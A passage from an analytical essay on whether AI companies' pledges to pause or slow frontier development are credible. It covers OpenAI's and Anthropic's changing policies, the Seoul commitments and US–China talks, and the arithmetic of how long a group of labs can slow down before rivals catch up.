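It is unclear whether the clause still applies. Altman published new principles for OpenAI on 26 April 2026, and Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals* (2026) reports that OpenAI will no longer step aside for a safer project. In *Our principles* (2026), Altman promises to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", but he doesn't mention the clause. He expects periods in which OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". This is a forecast, like Anthropic's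 sentence from June, and OpenAI could do what it describes while still competing.

Altman may have had a principled reason to drop the idea. Earlier that month he compared AGI to a "ring of power" and wrote that the only solution was to share the technology broadly and "for no one to have the ring", Euronews reported. Stop-and-assist would instead have put the talent of two leading companies behind one project.

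Yet OpenAI has not withdrawn the Charter, and its website still carried the stop-and-assist clause in June 2026. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which let OpenAI restructure without the state's objection, requires OpenAI's new for-profit company to publish the Charter as the principles it will use to carry out its mission. A comparison table in the *November update* from Not For Private Gain, a group that campaigned over the restructuring, therefore lists stop-and-assist among the commitments that survived it. But the memorandum does not specify a penalty for ignoring the clause or whether OpenAI may edit it, so a rival should give the clause very little weight.

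### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's promise was much more precise. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) defined AI Safety Levels, modelled loosely on the US government's levels for handling dangerous germs. Models with more dangerous capabilities would need stricter protection against theft and misuse. Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the safeguards for the next level.

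Under the policy, Anthropic would also measure the danger of its models against a world without other advanced AI systems, because the fact that other companies' models pose a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". The stated aim was to avoid a "race to the bottom". The policy had an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, but even then Anthropic would consult governments before loosening its restrictions.

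Anthropic had to act on part of this promise, and did so in May 2025 when it activated its third level of safeguards, which include classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons. By its own account, the burden on the company was reasonable. This counts only moderately in its favour, because an insincere company might also have accepted a reasonable burden.

Anthropic also loosened the policy over time. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post about the October 2024 version, quotes a new footnote to the rule on policy changes. In it, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. In March 2025, Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the tests for each level before building models at the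 level below. In May 2025, when it activated the third level, it decided that its security at that level did not need to stop sophisticated insiders. It argued that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of users with unguarded access, much more than from theft.

Anthropic made the big change on 24 February 2026 with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which separates what the company plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research. It added that this situation had not yet arisen.

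Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons in a post about the change:

- Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, which was not enough to prove that they were dangerous. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were out before the results were.
- Washington had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and governments had been slow to act on safety.
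- One company might be unable to meet the demands of the higher levels. RAND, a research institute, had called protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

Anthropic could have kept the old structure by defining the higher levels so loosely that it would always comply, but it decided that this would go against the policy's purpose. An executive also made the competitive argument, telling *TIME* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

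Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would now release models whenever it concluded from its own arguments that the benefits exceeded the risks. He still thought it more honest to break the commitments officially now than silently later.

He is probably right on both points. When a company withdraws a promise it no longer means to keep, its remaining promises become more informative, because a rival can assume it still means them. But Anthropic had anticipated the competitive argument in 2023 and had refused to let rivals' behaviour excuse its own. By 2026 the higher levels, which were much more burdensome, were close. A rival should conclude that Anthropic can keep a promise when the burden is moderate, but may rewrite it before the burden becomes very large.

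The rewrite also showed that Anthropic may publish a new version of its policy on the day it takes effect. The chief executive and the head of scaling policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's mission. If A could leave a joint pause by amending its pledge without advance notice, B might learn of it only after A had started training again. A pledge therefore needs a notice period for amendments as well as for withdrawal.

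### Matching rivals up or down

Anthropic replaced its promise with a set of "commitments related to competitors", which remain in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July. They apply to "highly capable" models, which are roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that have helped to double the pace of AI progress.

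Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment if it has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The delay would last until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, though it may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has "a significant lead". Amodei has written that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the delay would probably last a few months at most.

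If Anthropic has strong evidence that *all* competitors that have such models, or are about to, can make a strong case for safety, it will match or exceed their precautions. It writes that until its own precautions are that good, "we will delay AI development and deployment as needed". This is closer to a real conditional pledge than Anthropic's much-quoted sentence of June, because it contains "we will" and specifies which competitors count and when a delay would end. However, Anthropic judges the evidence itself, and it would be delaying to match its rivals' safeguards, which they could have put in place without slowing down.

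A third commitment applies if a single competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will then make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

Anthropic's policy does not require it to delay when it has no lead and only some of its competitors are careful. Suppose five companies are level. One has Anthropic's policy, three have excellent safeguards, and the fifth has poor ones. The company with the policy has no duty to delay, even though three of its four rivals are careful. In April 2026 Anthropic added that it might consider pausing in other circumstances too. The current version says that it "would strongly consider" this, which does not commit it to pause.

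OpenAI and Google DeepMind both left open the possibility of weaker safeguards if rivals lacked comparable ones. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a highly dangerous system without comparable ones. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what has happened, publicly acknowledge the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Google DeepMind wrote more vaguely in its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

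Such a clause works in the opposite way to a pledge of mutual restraint, which begins to restrain companies once they all agree. Under a relaxation clause, the companies start out restrained, and one careless company can free the others to weaken their safeguards. Suppose companies A to E all have safeguards worth 8 out of 10, and E cuts its own to 3. With a clause like OpenAI's, A to D could each drop to 4 and remain more protective than E. Each might honestly judge that its own cut adds little to the danger E has already created, but the four cuts together could add a great deal. A drafter who needs such a clause should require the companies to assess their cuts jointly.

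Clauses that let a company relax its commitments if a rival speeds up can help deter rivals from doing so. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms stay slow because each expects that if it speeds up, the other will too, and announcing that response in advance makes the threat more believable. But the clause deters a rival only if that rival would lose something when the others relaxed. A reckless latecomer might not care, and the clause would then only give the careful companies a way out of their commitments.

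### The promises made in Seoul

At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 frontier AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and China's Zhipu AI. They promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define the level at which a risk would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below that level.

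In March 2025, a month after the deadline, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and tracks such frameworks, counted published policies from 12 of the 20 signatories. All five leading US developers were on the list, though xAI's policy was still a draft. None of the Chinese signatories was on it.

This is a respectable result for a voluntary promise, but publishing a document takes little effort. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly like its own within months of its first policy, so for these three companies part of the promise described what they were already doing. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* adds that such frameworks served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union.

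The most demanding part was the promise not to build a model whose risks a company could not contain. No signatory has announced that it gave up a model for this reason, and METR's count of documents does not show whether one should have. Anthropic signed this unconditional promise to stop in the extreme case, which is hard to reconcile with its February 2026 rewrite, where it says it cannot commit unilaterally to the precautions it thinks necessary. The Seoul record therefore gives some reason to expect that companies will publish what they promise to publish, but little reason to expect that they will stop building a model when its risks cannot be contained.

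### Anthropic's steps of November 2026

Nine months after withdrawing its promise to pause, Anthropic slowed part of its work without waiting for anyone else. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that Anthropic had decided its next generation of models needed better alignment and security than it could then provide. It therefore delayed pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he was prepared to extend the delay if necessary.

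Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. This wait is an experiment, and is much shorter than the 60-to-90-day wait Amodei wants the law to require. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley pointed to another sacrifice described in the essay: Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety.

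Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5 to 7% of the six weeks.

The estimate comes from the project's computer model of how AI progress speeds up as AI takes over more of the research. The group uses the model to estimate how much a policy delays certain milestones, and the results are medians of wide distributions. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic has delayed one training run while the rest of its research continues. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay.

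In the same model, the 14-day wait has a much larger effect, even though it looks like the smaller sacrifice. If Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid acceleration, it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The wait recurs with every major AI model, and each time it delays a tool that would speed up the next round of research. People drafting a pledge may therefore achieve more with a short delay to such tools than with a longer delay elsewhere.

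Amodei and Lifland could both be right, because launching six weeks late could lose Anthropic customers and part of its lead while barely delaying dangerous capabilities. Those losses matter to a rival trying to judge whether Anthropic is sincere, but everyone else has reason to care about how much time the delay gained.

### What a costly step tells rivals

A sacrifice doesn't prove that a company is sincere if an insincere company would lose just as much by making it. Suppose B will stop if it believes A. In the payoff tables above, a sincere A, with assurance-game payoffs, then gets 3 instead of 1, so it should be willing to give up as much as 2 to be believed. An insincere A, with prisoner's-dilemma payoffs, plans to race once B has stopped. It gets 4 instead of 1, so it should be willing to give up as much as 3.

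A step is convincing only if an insincere company would lose much more by taking it than a sincere one would. Here the insincere company would have to lose over 3 and the sincere one under 2. A training delay partly meets this test, because lost time hurts most for a company that cares above all about being first. But Anthropic can continue its other research during the delay and may recover much of what it lost. Six weeks is probably too short to distinguish a sincere company from an insincere one.

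Judging whether Anthropic's delay was sincere also requires ruling out other motives. Another commenter, Archimedes, asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the time and computing power on later stages of training anyway. Jacob Young replied that a whistleblower would probably expose a fake pause announced so publicly. Lotz notes that the announcement came less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut and shortly before power changed hands in Washington. Amodei presented the steps as a demonstration of the principles he wants Congress to adopt. None of this makes the delay insincere, but a company that wanted only favourable laws might have done the same.

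Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes a similarly mixed view of Amodei's claim that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it loses out in the short term, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has its decision forced by circumstances in ways that are hard to see from outside.

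Even a perfect record of keeping promises is weaker evidence near the end of a race. The commenter Afterimage did not expect Amodei to fake a pause now, since Anthropic would lose trust for a very minor gain, but made an exception for the last few months before superintelligence. A company has reason to protect its reputation only while it expects to need it later. If A believes that its next model will decide everything, B can infer little from A's good conduct over ten earlier models about how A will act on the eleventh, which is the one B most needs to predict.

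A company's sacrifices can still influence rivals even if they don't prove its sincerity. Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. After a few such conversations, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, a rival may copy the 14-day wait to keep its researchers, whatever it thinks of Anthropic's motives. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's strategy of leading by example also encourages others to race towards superintelligence, because a company's example has the most influence when it is ahead.

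A small step is perhaps most useful as an opening move. In the assurance game, A keeps racing because it has doubts about B, and A learns nothing about B from its own sacrifices, however large. But A can adopt a 14-day wait, invite B, C, D and E to do the same by a certain date, and offer to lengthen its own wait if they do. A would learn something about them from their answers, and would delay each of its models by two weeks.

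## Deciding which companies and countries must join

A company that invites four rivals to join its slowdown assumes that those four are the right ones to ask. The statements of 2026 mostly make the promise depend on everyone, which avoids this choice. Hassabis wanted the whole world to agree, and Stop the AI Race wants every major lab to agree. This is the most demanding condition possible, because a single refusal releases all the others from the promise.

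Suppose company A promises to pause if all its rivals do, and each rival independently has a 90% chance of agreeing. With four rivals, the chance that all of them agree is 0.9⁴, or 66%. With twenty, the number of companies that signed the Seoul commitments, it is 12%. Real companies influence one another, so these figures are only illustrations, but adding another company to the condition can never make it easier to meet.

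The condition also lets a small developer that could never have overtaken A block the pause or demand concessions in return for signing. A chief executive who would rather not slow down can always find a company somewhere in the world that refuses to join. Whoever drafts the pledge therefore needs to know whose absence would do real harm, which depends on how far behind the absent companies are and how much the others slow down.

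### How long a group can slow down alone

Suppose a group of companies is *L* months ahead of the nearest outsider, meaning the outsider can do today what the group's leader could do *L* months ago. The group then slows to a fraction *s* of its former speed, while outsiders don't slow down. Each month the outsider makes one month's worth of progress and the group makes *s* months' worth, so the gap shrinks by 1 − *s* months. The lead is gone after *L*/(1 − *s*) months. An 8-month lead lasts 8 months under a full pause, 16 at half speed and 32 at three-quarters speed.

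A gentler slowdown can last longer, but the total delay is the same. Sixteen months at half speed puts the group 8 months behind where it would have been, as does a full pause of 8 months. Whatever speed the companies choose, they can delay by *L* months in total before an outsider draws level, or by less if they want to keep some of their lead.

A drafter can use the same arithmetic to work out who has to join. Slowing to a fraction *s* of normal speed for *T* months requires every developer less than *T*(1 − *s*) months behind the leader to take part. A one-year pause therefore needs everyone within 12 months of the leader, while a year at half speed needs only those within 6. A developer three years behind doesn't need to join in either case, but it could prevent both slowdowns by refusing if the pledge says "if everyone else does".

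### Four ways to choose the parties

Suppose company A leads, B is one month behind it, C is two months behind and D is five. All four are American. E, a Chinese company, is eight months behind A.

| Who must join | Members | Nearest outsider | Full pause lasts | Half speed lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every developer in the world | A to E and all others | None | No limit | No limit |
| Everyone within six months of the leader | A, B, C, D | E, 8 months behind | 8 months | 16 months |
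| The three leading US companies | A, B, C | D, 5 months behind | 5 months | 10 months |
| A first group of two that others may join | A, B | C, 2 months behind | 2 months | 4 months |

Only a worldwide pledge could support a pause of many years, because any company or country left outside could gain by racing ahead while the others paused. Its weakness is that any one of them could block it by refusing to join, and many would have to agree. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American frontier companies with a changing group of dozens in China.

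A distance rule takes the veto away from companies that are far behind. If it requires every company within six months of the leader to join, it also guarantees that the group can pause for at least six months, or run at half speed for at least a year, before any outsider catches up. But someone has to measure the distance, and a company just beyond the cutoff may be close behind and advancing quickly.

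A pledge among the leading US companies needs only a few signatures, and all the signatories answer to the same government. It resembles the second step of Amodei's plan, though that step covers companies in all democratic countries. Such a pledge fails if the list of signatories is too short. Meta was absent from the statements of 12 September, so a pledge among the four companies whose leaders spoke that day would leave out an American rival as well as the Chinese ones.

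A first group can start before others join, and in a small way one already exists. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow Anthropic in admitting them. Each new member also widens the group's lead over the nearest outsider. If C joins A and B, that lead rises from two months to five, and if D joins too, it rises to eight. But C may prefer to wait, because with A and B at half speed it would catch up with A in four months. A first group should therefore begin with a slowdown small enough to sustain without C and deepen it as others sign.

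A drafter can combine the last idea with a distance rule. Anyone may join, but only a refusal by a company within the set distance frees the others from their pledges.

### How far ahead the United States is

The US lead over China determines how much A, B, C and D could do without E. Most estimates in months fall between four and nine. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that the gap might reach nine months as Chinese labs face export controls and a crackdown on copying.

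Other observers think America's lead has almost vanished. In July the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, which beat the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a test of front-end coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* puts the gap at a couple of weeks. It also quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, who argued that China had caught up.

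The size of the gap depends on the skill. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 was well behind the leading US models at exploiting software flaws, although CAISI based its estimate for that model on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. A gap in hacking ability is more relevant than a gap in web design to a pledge meant to prevent catastrophes.

Some of the smallest figures are percentages rather than lengths of time. Caixin Global (2026) cites a 2.7% gap between the best US and Chinese models, from Stanford's AI Index, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives around 3%. A 3% gap could mean that China is two months behind or a year behind, depending on how long the US took to gain its last 3%.

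Even estimates in months depend on the method. Companies release models at intervals, so a Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an earlier American one. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 lists three ways to estimate the lag: count from the nearest frontier model that scored above the follower, count from the nearest one that scored below it, or compare trend lines. The choice can change the estimate a lot. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, have trailed closed ones by 8 points on its capabilities index and by four months. But it finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take almost seven months.

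All these comparisons leave out models that companies have not released. Goldstein's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* recounts that Anthropic withheld its Mythos Preview model from release in April, so the real lead may have been longer than the public one. A drafter should plan for a range of leads. Using Epoch's minimum, average and maximum figures for the lead, a group of all the capable US companies could run at half speed for 8, 14 or 28 months before a Chinese company caught up. A plan that needs two years at half speed works only near the top of that range.

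### When followers learn from the leaders

The formula assumes that outsiders keep their speed when the group slows down, but they may slow down too, because they learn from the leaders' models and published methods. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, argue that the relevant question is how far behind Chinese models would be if US companies slowed down. They divide Chinese capabilities into those that come from China's own chips, talent and data, and those that come from the United States. The latter come through smuggled chips, espionage, purchased training environments, the use of US models for research, and distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs).

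Suppose that E, working alone, would move at half the leaders' usual speed. The other half of its speed comes from copying, and this part shrinks in proportion as the gap closes, because there is less left to copy. E's speed is then 0.5 + 0.5 × (gap/8), with the gap measured in months. When the gap is eight months, E moves as fast as leaders at full speed, so it stays eight months behind them.

| Group's speed | Lead lasts if E is independent | Lead lasts if E relies on copying |
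|---|---|---|
| Full pause | 8 months | About 11 months |
| One quarter | About 11 months | About 18 months |
| One half | 16 months | E never draws level |
| Three quarters | 32 months | E never gets closer than 4 months |

Copying removes the limit on how much time the group can gain, as long as the members move at least as fast as E could alone. E can then approach them but not pass them, which favours slowing down over stopping. If the members could prevent all copying, E would never gain on them while they moved at half speed, and a full pause would last 16 months instead of 11. tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation because it plausibly contributes a lot and is comparatively easy to fix.

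Nobody knows how much of E's speed comes from copying. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models, and that American firms help supply the training data. The committee was also arguing for penalties on such extraction, so a drafter should not treat its finding as a measurement.

Outsiders could also speed up. Customers, investors and researchers may leave companies that have slowed down for ones that haven't, and followers can still study models that are already public during a pause.

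The group can slow down more if its members start out faster than the outsiders, because the *s* in the formula has to be measured against the outsiders' speed. Amodei thinks US progress has become drastically faster since the summer because AI now helps to build its successors. If A to D now move twice as fast as E, they can halve their speed without losing any of their lead.

### Should US companies spend their lead?

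Sacks objects that slowing down lets adversaries who don't share these safety concerns catch up. If outsiders' progress doesn't depend on US companies, he is right that they would gain ground, since each month that US companies delay alone shortens their lead by a month. But this is a decisive reason not to slow down only if losing a month of the lead does more harm than a month of extra safety work does good, and he and Amodei disagree about that.

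Amodei thinks US companies can slow down by as much as their lead over China, but no more. He also wants to protect that lead. In November he paired coordination with China with "holding the line on export controls", which limit China's access to advanced chips. Anthropic had argued earlier in the year that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and mainly need to avoid squandering it. Export controls probably let US companies slow down alone for longer, but they may also make Beijing less willing to slow down with them.

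The AI Futures Project thinks this budget is too small. Lifland writes that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, that the US lead is much shorter than that, and that an international deal is therefore probably necessary. He reads Amodei as implying that a domestic slowdown could be enough, though he concedes that Amodei doesn't say so. If making superintelligence safe takes five extra years, even the largest gap Epoch has recorded, 14 months, would cover less than a quarter of that time.

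Lifland and his colleagues propose that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. US companies would resume only if the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race. They would then go as slowly as they could without losing, while the United States tried to slow China down.

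This plan uses up lead time before anyone knows whether China will respond. If the lead is seven months and outsiders progress independently, six months of failed talks would leave a lead of one month, and going "as slowly as possible without losing" would then mean going at almost full speed. The plan makes sense if a pause greatly improves the chance of a deal, or if a few months of safety work would not have made much difference.

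Who must join depends mainly on how long the safety work will take. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Lifland doesn't believe researchers are that close. A pledge can be useful on either view if it has two stages. US companies would promise a moderate slowdown that fits within their lead, and a much deeper one that takes effect only if the Chinese developers within the set distance join.

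### What China has said about mutual restraint

Chinese companies have said much less than American ones. Zhipu AI signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, but those promises were unilateral.

The Chinese government has gone further in public, though not as far as a slowdown. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. In *Urgent* (2026), China's state news agency, Xinhua, announced the same two steps as the White House. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. In *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, Wu (2026) reported no major breakthroughs but cited experts who thought the steps were important.

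Xi said during the visit that AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it threatens humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reported that Beijing called the dialogue an "important pathway" two days after Xi's return.

In November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and China would share methods for testing models and alert each other to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The plan includes no commitment to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). On 19 November Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum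 Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026), although Washington had just tightened its chip restrictions. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, and Trump opposed global rules (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). On 20 November Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

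Amodei's September essay, as summarised by ABC News, ranks possible agreements with China by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would have both countries test models before release, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder still. Amodei thinks slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage, and compares it to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side its deterrent. On this scale, the military agreement is near the easy end and sharing test methods is a start on the middle level, but neither comes close to a speed limit.

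Goldstein, a specialist in technology and security, suspects that China is interested in safeguards largely because they would reduce the American lead. Even if so, that motive would not rule out every deal. A country that is behind should like an agreement that slows only the leader and dislike one that keeps everyone at their current level. A speed limit that binds mainly the fastest companies may therefore be more acceptable to Beijing than a full pause, and less acceptable to Washington. None of the autumn's announcements mentions an American offer to slow down, so they don't test Bessent's claim that the Chinese would refuse.

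### A first group of two governments

The most detailed proposal for an international halt also begins with a small group. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. By the formula above, if the leaders slowed to half speed instead of pausing, those leads would last about one year and about four years.

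Under the draft, the United States and China would lead an executive council, which could later admit other powerful states. The council would stay small so that it could change the rules quickly, but as many countries as possible would join the agreement itself. Members would get security and access to AI infrastructure, and holdouts could face sanctions. As a last resort, members would disrupt a holdout's work on superintelligence.

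The agreement would apply to chips and training runs, whichever company owned them. It would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. A start-up that nobody had heard of when the treaty was signed would therefore have to comply as soon as it bought its seventeenth chip. (Finding such chips abroad is a separate difficulty.)

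Scher and his colleagues admit that the political will for such a treaty does not exist and that it would require the US to give up its technological lead. The treaty is also far stricter than anything company leaders have suggested. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times the computing power the treaty would allow. But Lifland names the draft as one of two deals worth pursuing. Companies could also borrow its structure, a small founding group that others can join, for a much milder pledge.

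### Open-weight developers and newcomers

Once a company has published a model's weights, it cannot take them back, and anyone can keep improving them. If D pauses a month after publishing its best model, a newcomer can continue from there. By Epoch's estimate, a newcomer that builds on the best open-weight model starts about four months behind the frontier. A pledge should therefore require open-weight developers within the set distance to join, and bar members from publishing new models' weights during the slowdown.

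This condition could be hard for Chinese developers to accept. The House Homeland Security Committee describes open-weight release as a deliberate national strategy, backed by state policy and capital, to make other countries depend on Chinese models.

Relying on a list of named companies could also leave out newcomers. Gul recalls that hardly anyone had heard of DeepSeek before early 2025, when it caused US technology stocks to lose $1 trillion in value. By November 2025, Moonshot had the most capable Chinese model, and CAISI observed that a growing number of Chinese companies were reaching the frontier of Chinese AI.

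A pledge can instead define the frontier by a score, so that its membership changes as models improve. At 14 points a year, six months of progress on Epoch's index is 7 points. The text could define a frontier developer as anyone who has *trained* a model that scores within 7 points of the best one, and require the adjudicator to revise the list every three months. The word "trained" matters because otherwise every business that runs a downloaded copy of Kimi K3 might count.

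Such a rule also warns the members before an outsider catches up. Suppose A to D pause completely while E is eight months, or about 9.3 points, behind. After two months E comes within 7 points and the adjudicator adds it to the list, which leaves the members six months to persuade E to join before it draws level. If the members slowed to half speed instead, the warning would come after four months and they would have another twelve to persuade E.

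The score alone is not enough to decide who must join. Epoch's 90% confidence interval for OpenAI's o1-mini, for example, is about 5 points wide, or more than four months of progress, so a company near the threshold could argue that it falls on either side. A company could also stay off the list by keeping its best model secret. A second test based on computing power would catch some developers before they release anything, though it would miss those that use distillation to reach a high score with little computing power. Counting a developer as soon as it meets either test is safer.

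The pledge must also specify what happens if a newcomer to the list refuses to sign. If the refusal released everyone from the pledge, each newcomer would get the veto that the distance rule was meant to remove. The signatories could instead agree to speed up only to E's pace, which would hold their lead at six months while they kept negotiating.

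## Defining what stops, what starts it and what ends it

AI companies could all agree to slow down and each mean something different by it. Leicht (2026) writes in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that the problem with pacing is that "no one knows what that means". For example, one company might cancel a large training run while another only postponed a release, and both could honestly say they had kept their word.

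### Four things a company could stop

| Restricted act | What it slows | What can continue | Obvious way round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs above a set amount of computing power | The next, larger model | Serving customers, small experiments, improving existing models | Find methods that get more out of a smaller run |
| Release of new models | Misuse by outsiders | All research, including research that uses the unreleased model | Use the model inside the company |
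| Use of a new model to build the next one | The loop in which each model speeds up work on its successor | Research with older models, safety work | Make many small upgrades, none of which counts as a new model |
| Capabilities research above a set share of computing power | Experiments and training of every size | Serving customers, safety research | Label capabilities research as safety research, or rent computers elsewhere |

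A limit on training runs is probably closest to what most people mean by a pause. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) distinguishes a pause that stops only frontier training runs from one that also stops small-scale capabilities research. This matters because methods found on small models also improve large ones. If new methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability, a limit of 10²⁶ operations allows a model as capable as one that previously required 2 × 10²⁶. Whoever adjudicates the pledge would have to keep lowering the limit to hold capabilities steady.

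A halt on releases slows development least. Anthropic recently stopped the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. That protects the public from misuse of those models, but a company that halts releases can still use an unreleased model to build a better one.

A cap on capabilities research limits the whole research programme at once. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) count towards the cap all computing power used for work that improves capabilities, even if the same work also improves safety. This includes training, experiments on algorithms and data, the company's own use of AI for either, and customers' conversations if the company later trains on them. In their example, a company cuts capabilities research from 64% to 19% of its computing power and raises the share that serves customers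 from 19% to 51%.

In a post about the same proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, the period when AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They would use that year to negotiate something more durable.

Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company could evade any of the limits on research or training by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored computers.

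A promise to spend more on safety differs from a promise to slow down. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its computing power among capabilities research, safety research and customers. In this model, extra safety research delays new capabilities if its computing power comes from capabilities research, but not if it comes from customers.

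Gan's results also cast some doubt on whether slowing down is worth the trouble. In the baseline case, moving computing power from customers to safety work, most of it early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is smaller. The best rule he tested that also cuts capabilities research lowers the chance by at most one more percentage point. The result depends on assumptions about how much a given amount of computing power improves safety, which nobody knows. Still, a company that refuses to slow down could be asked to promise to move computing power from customers to safety work instead.

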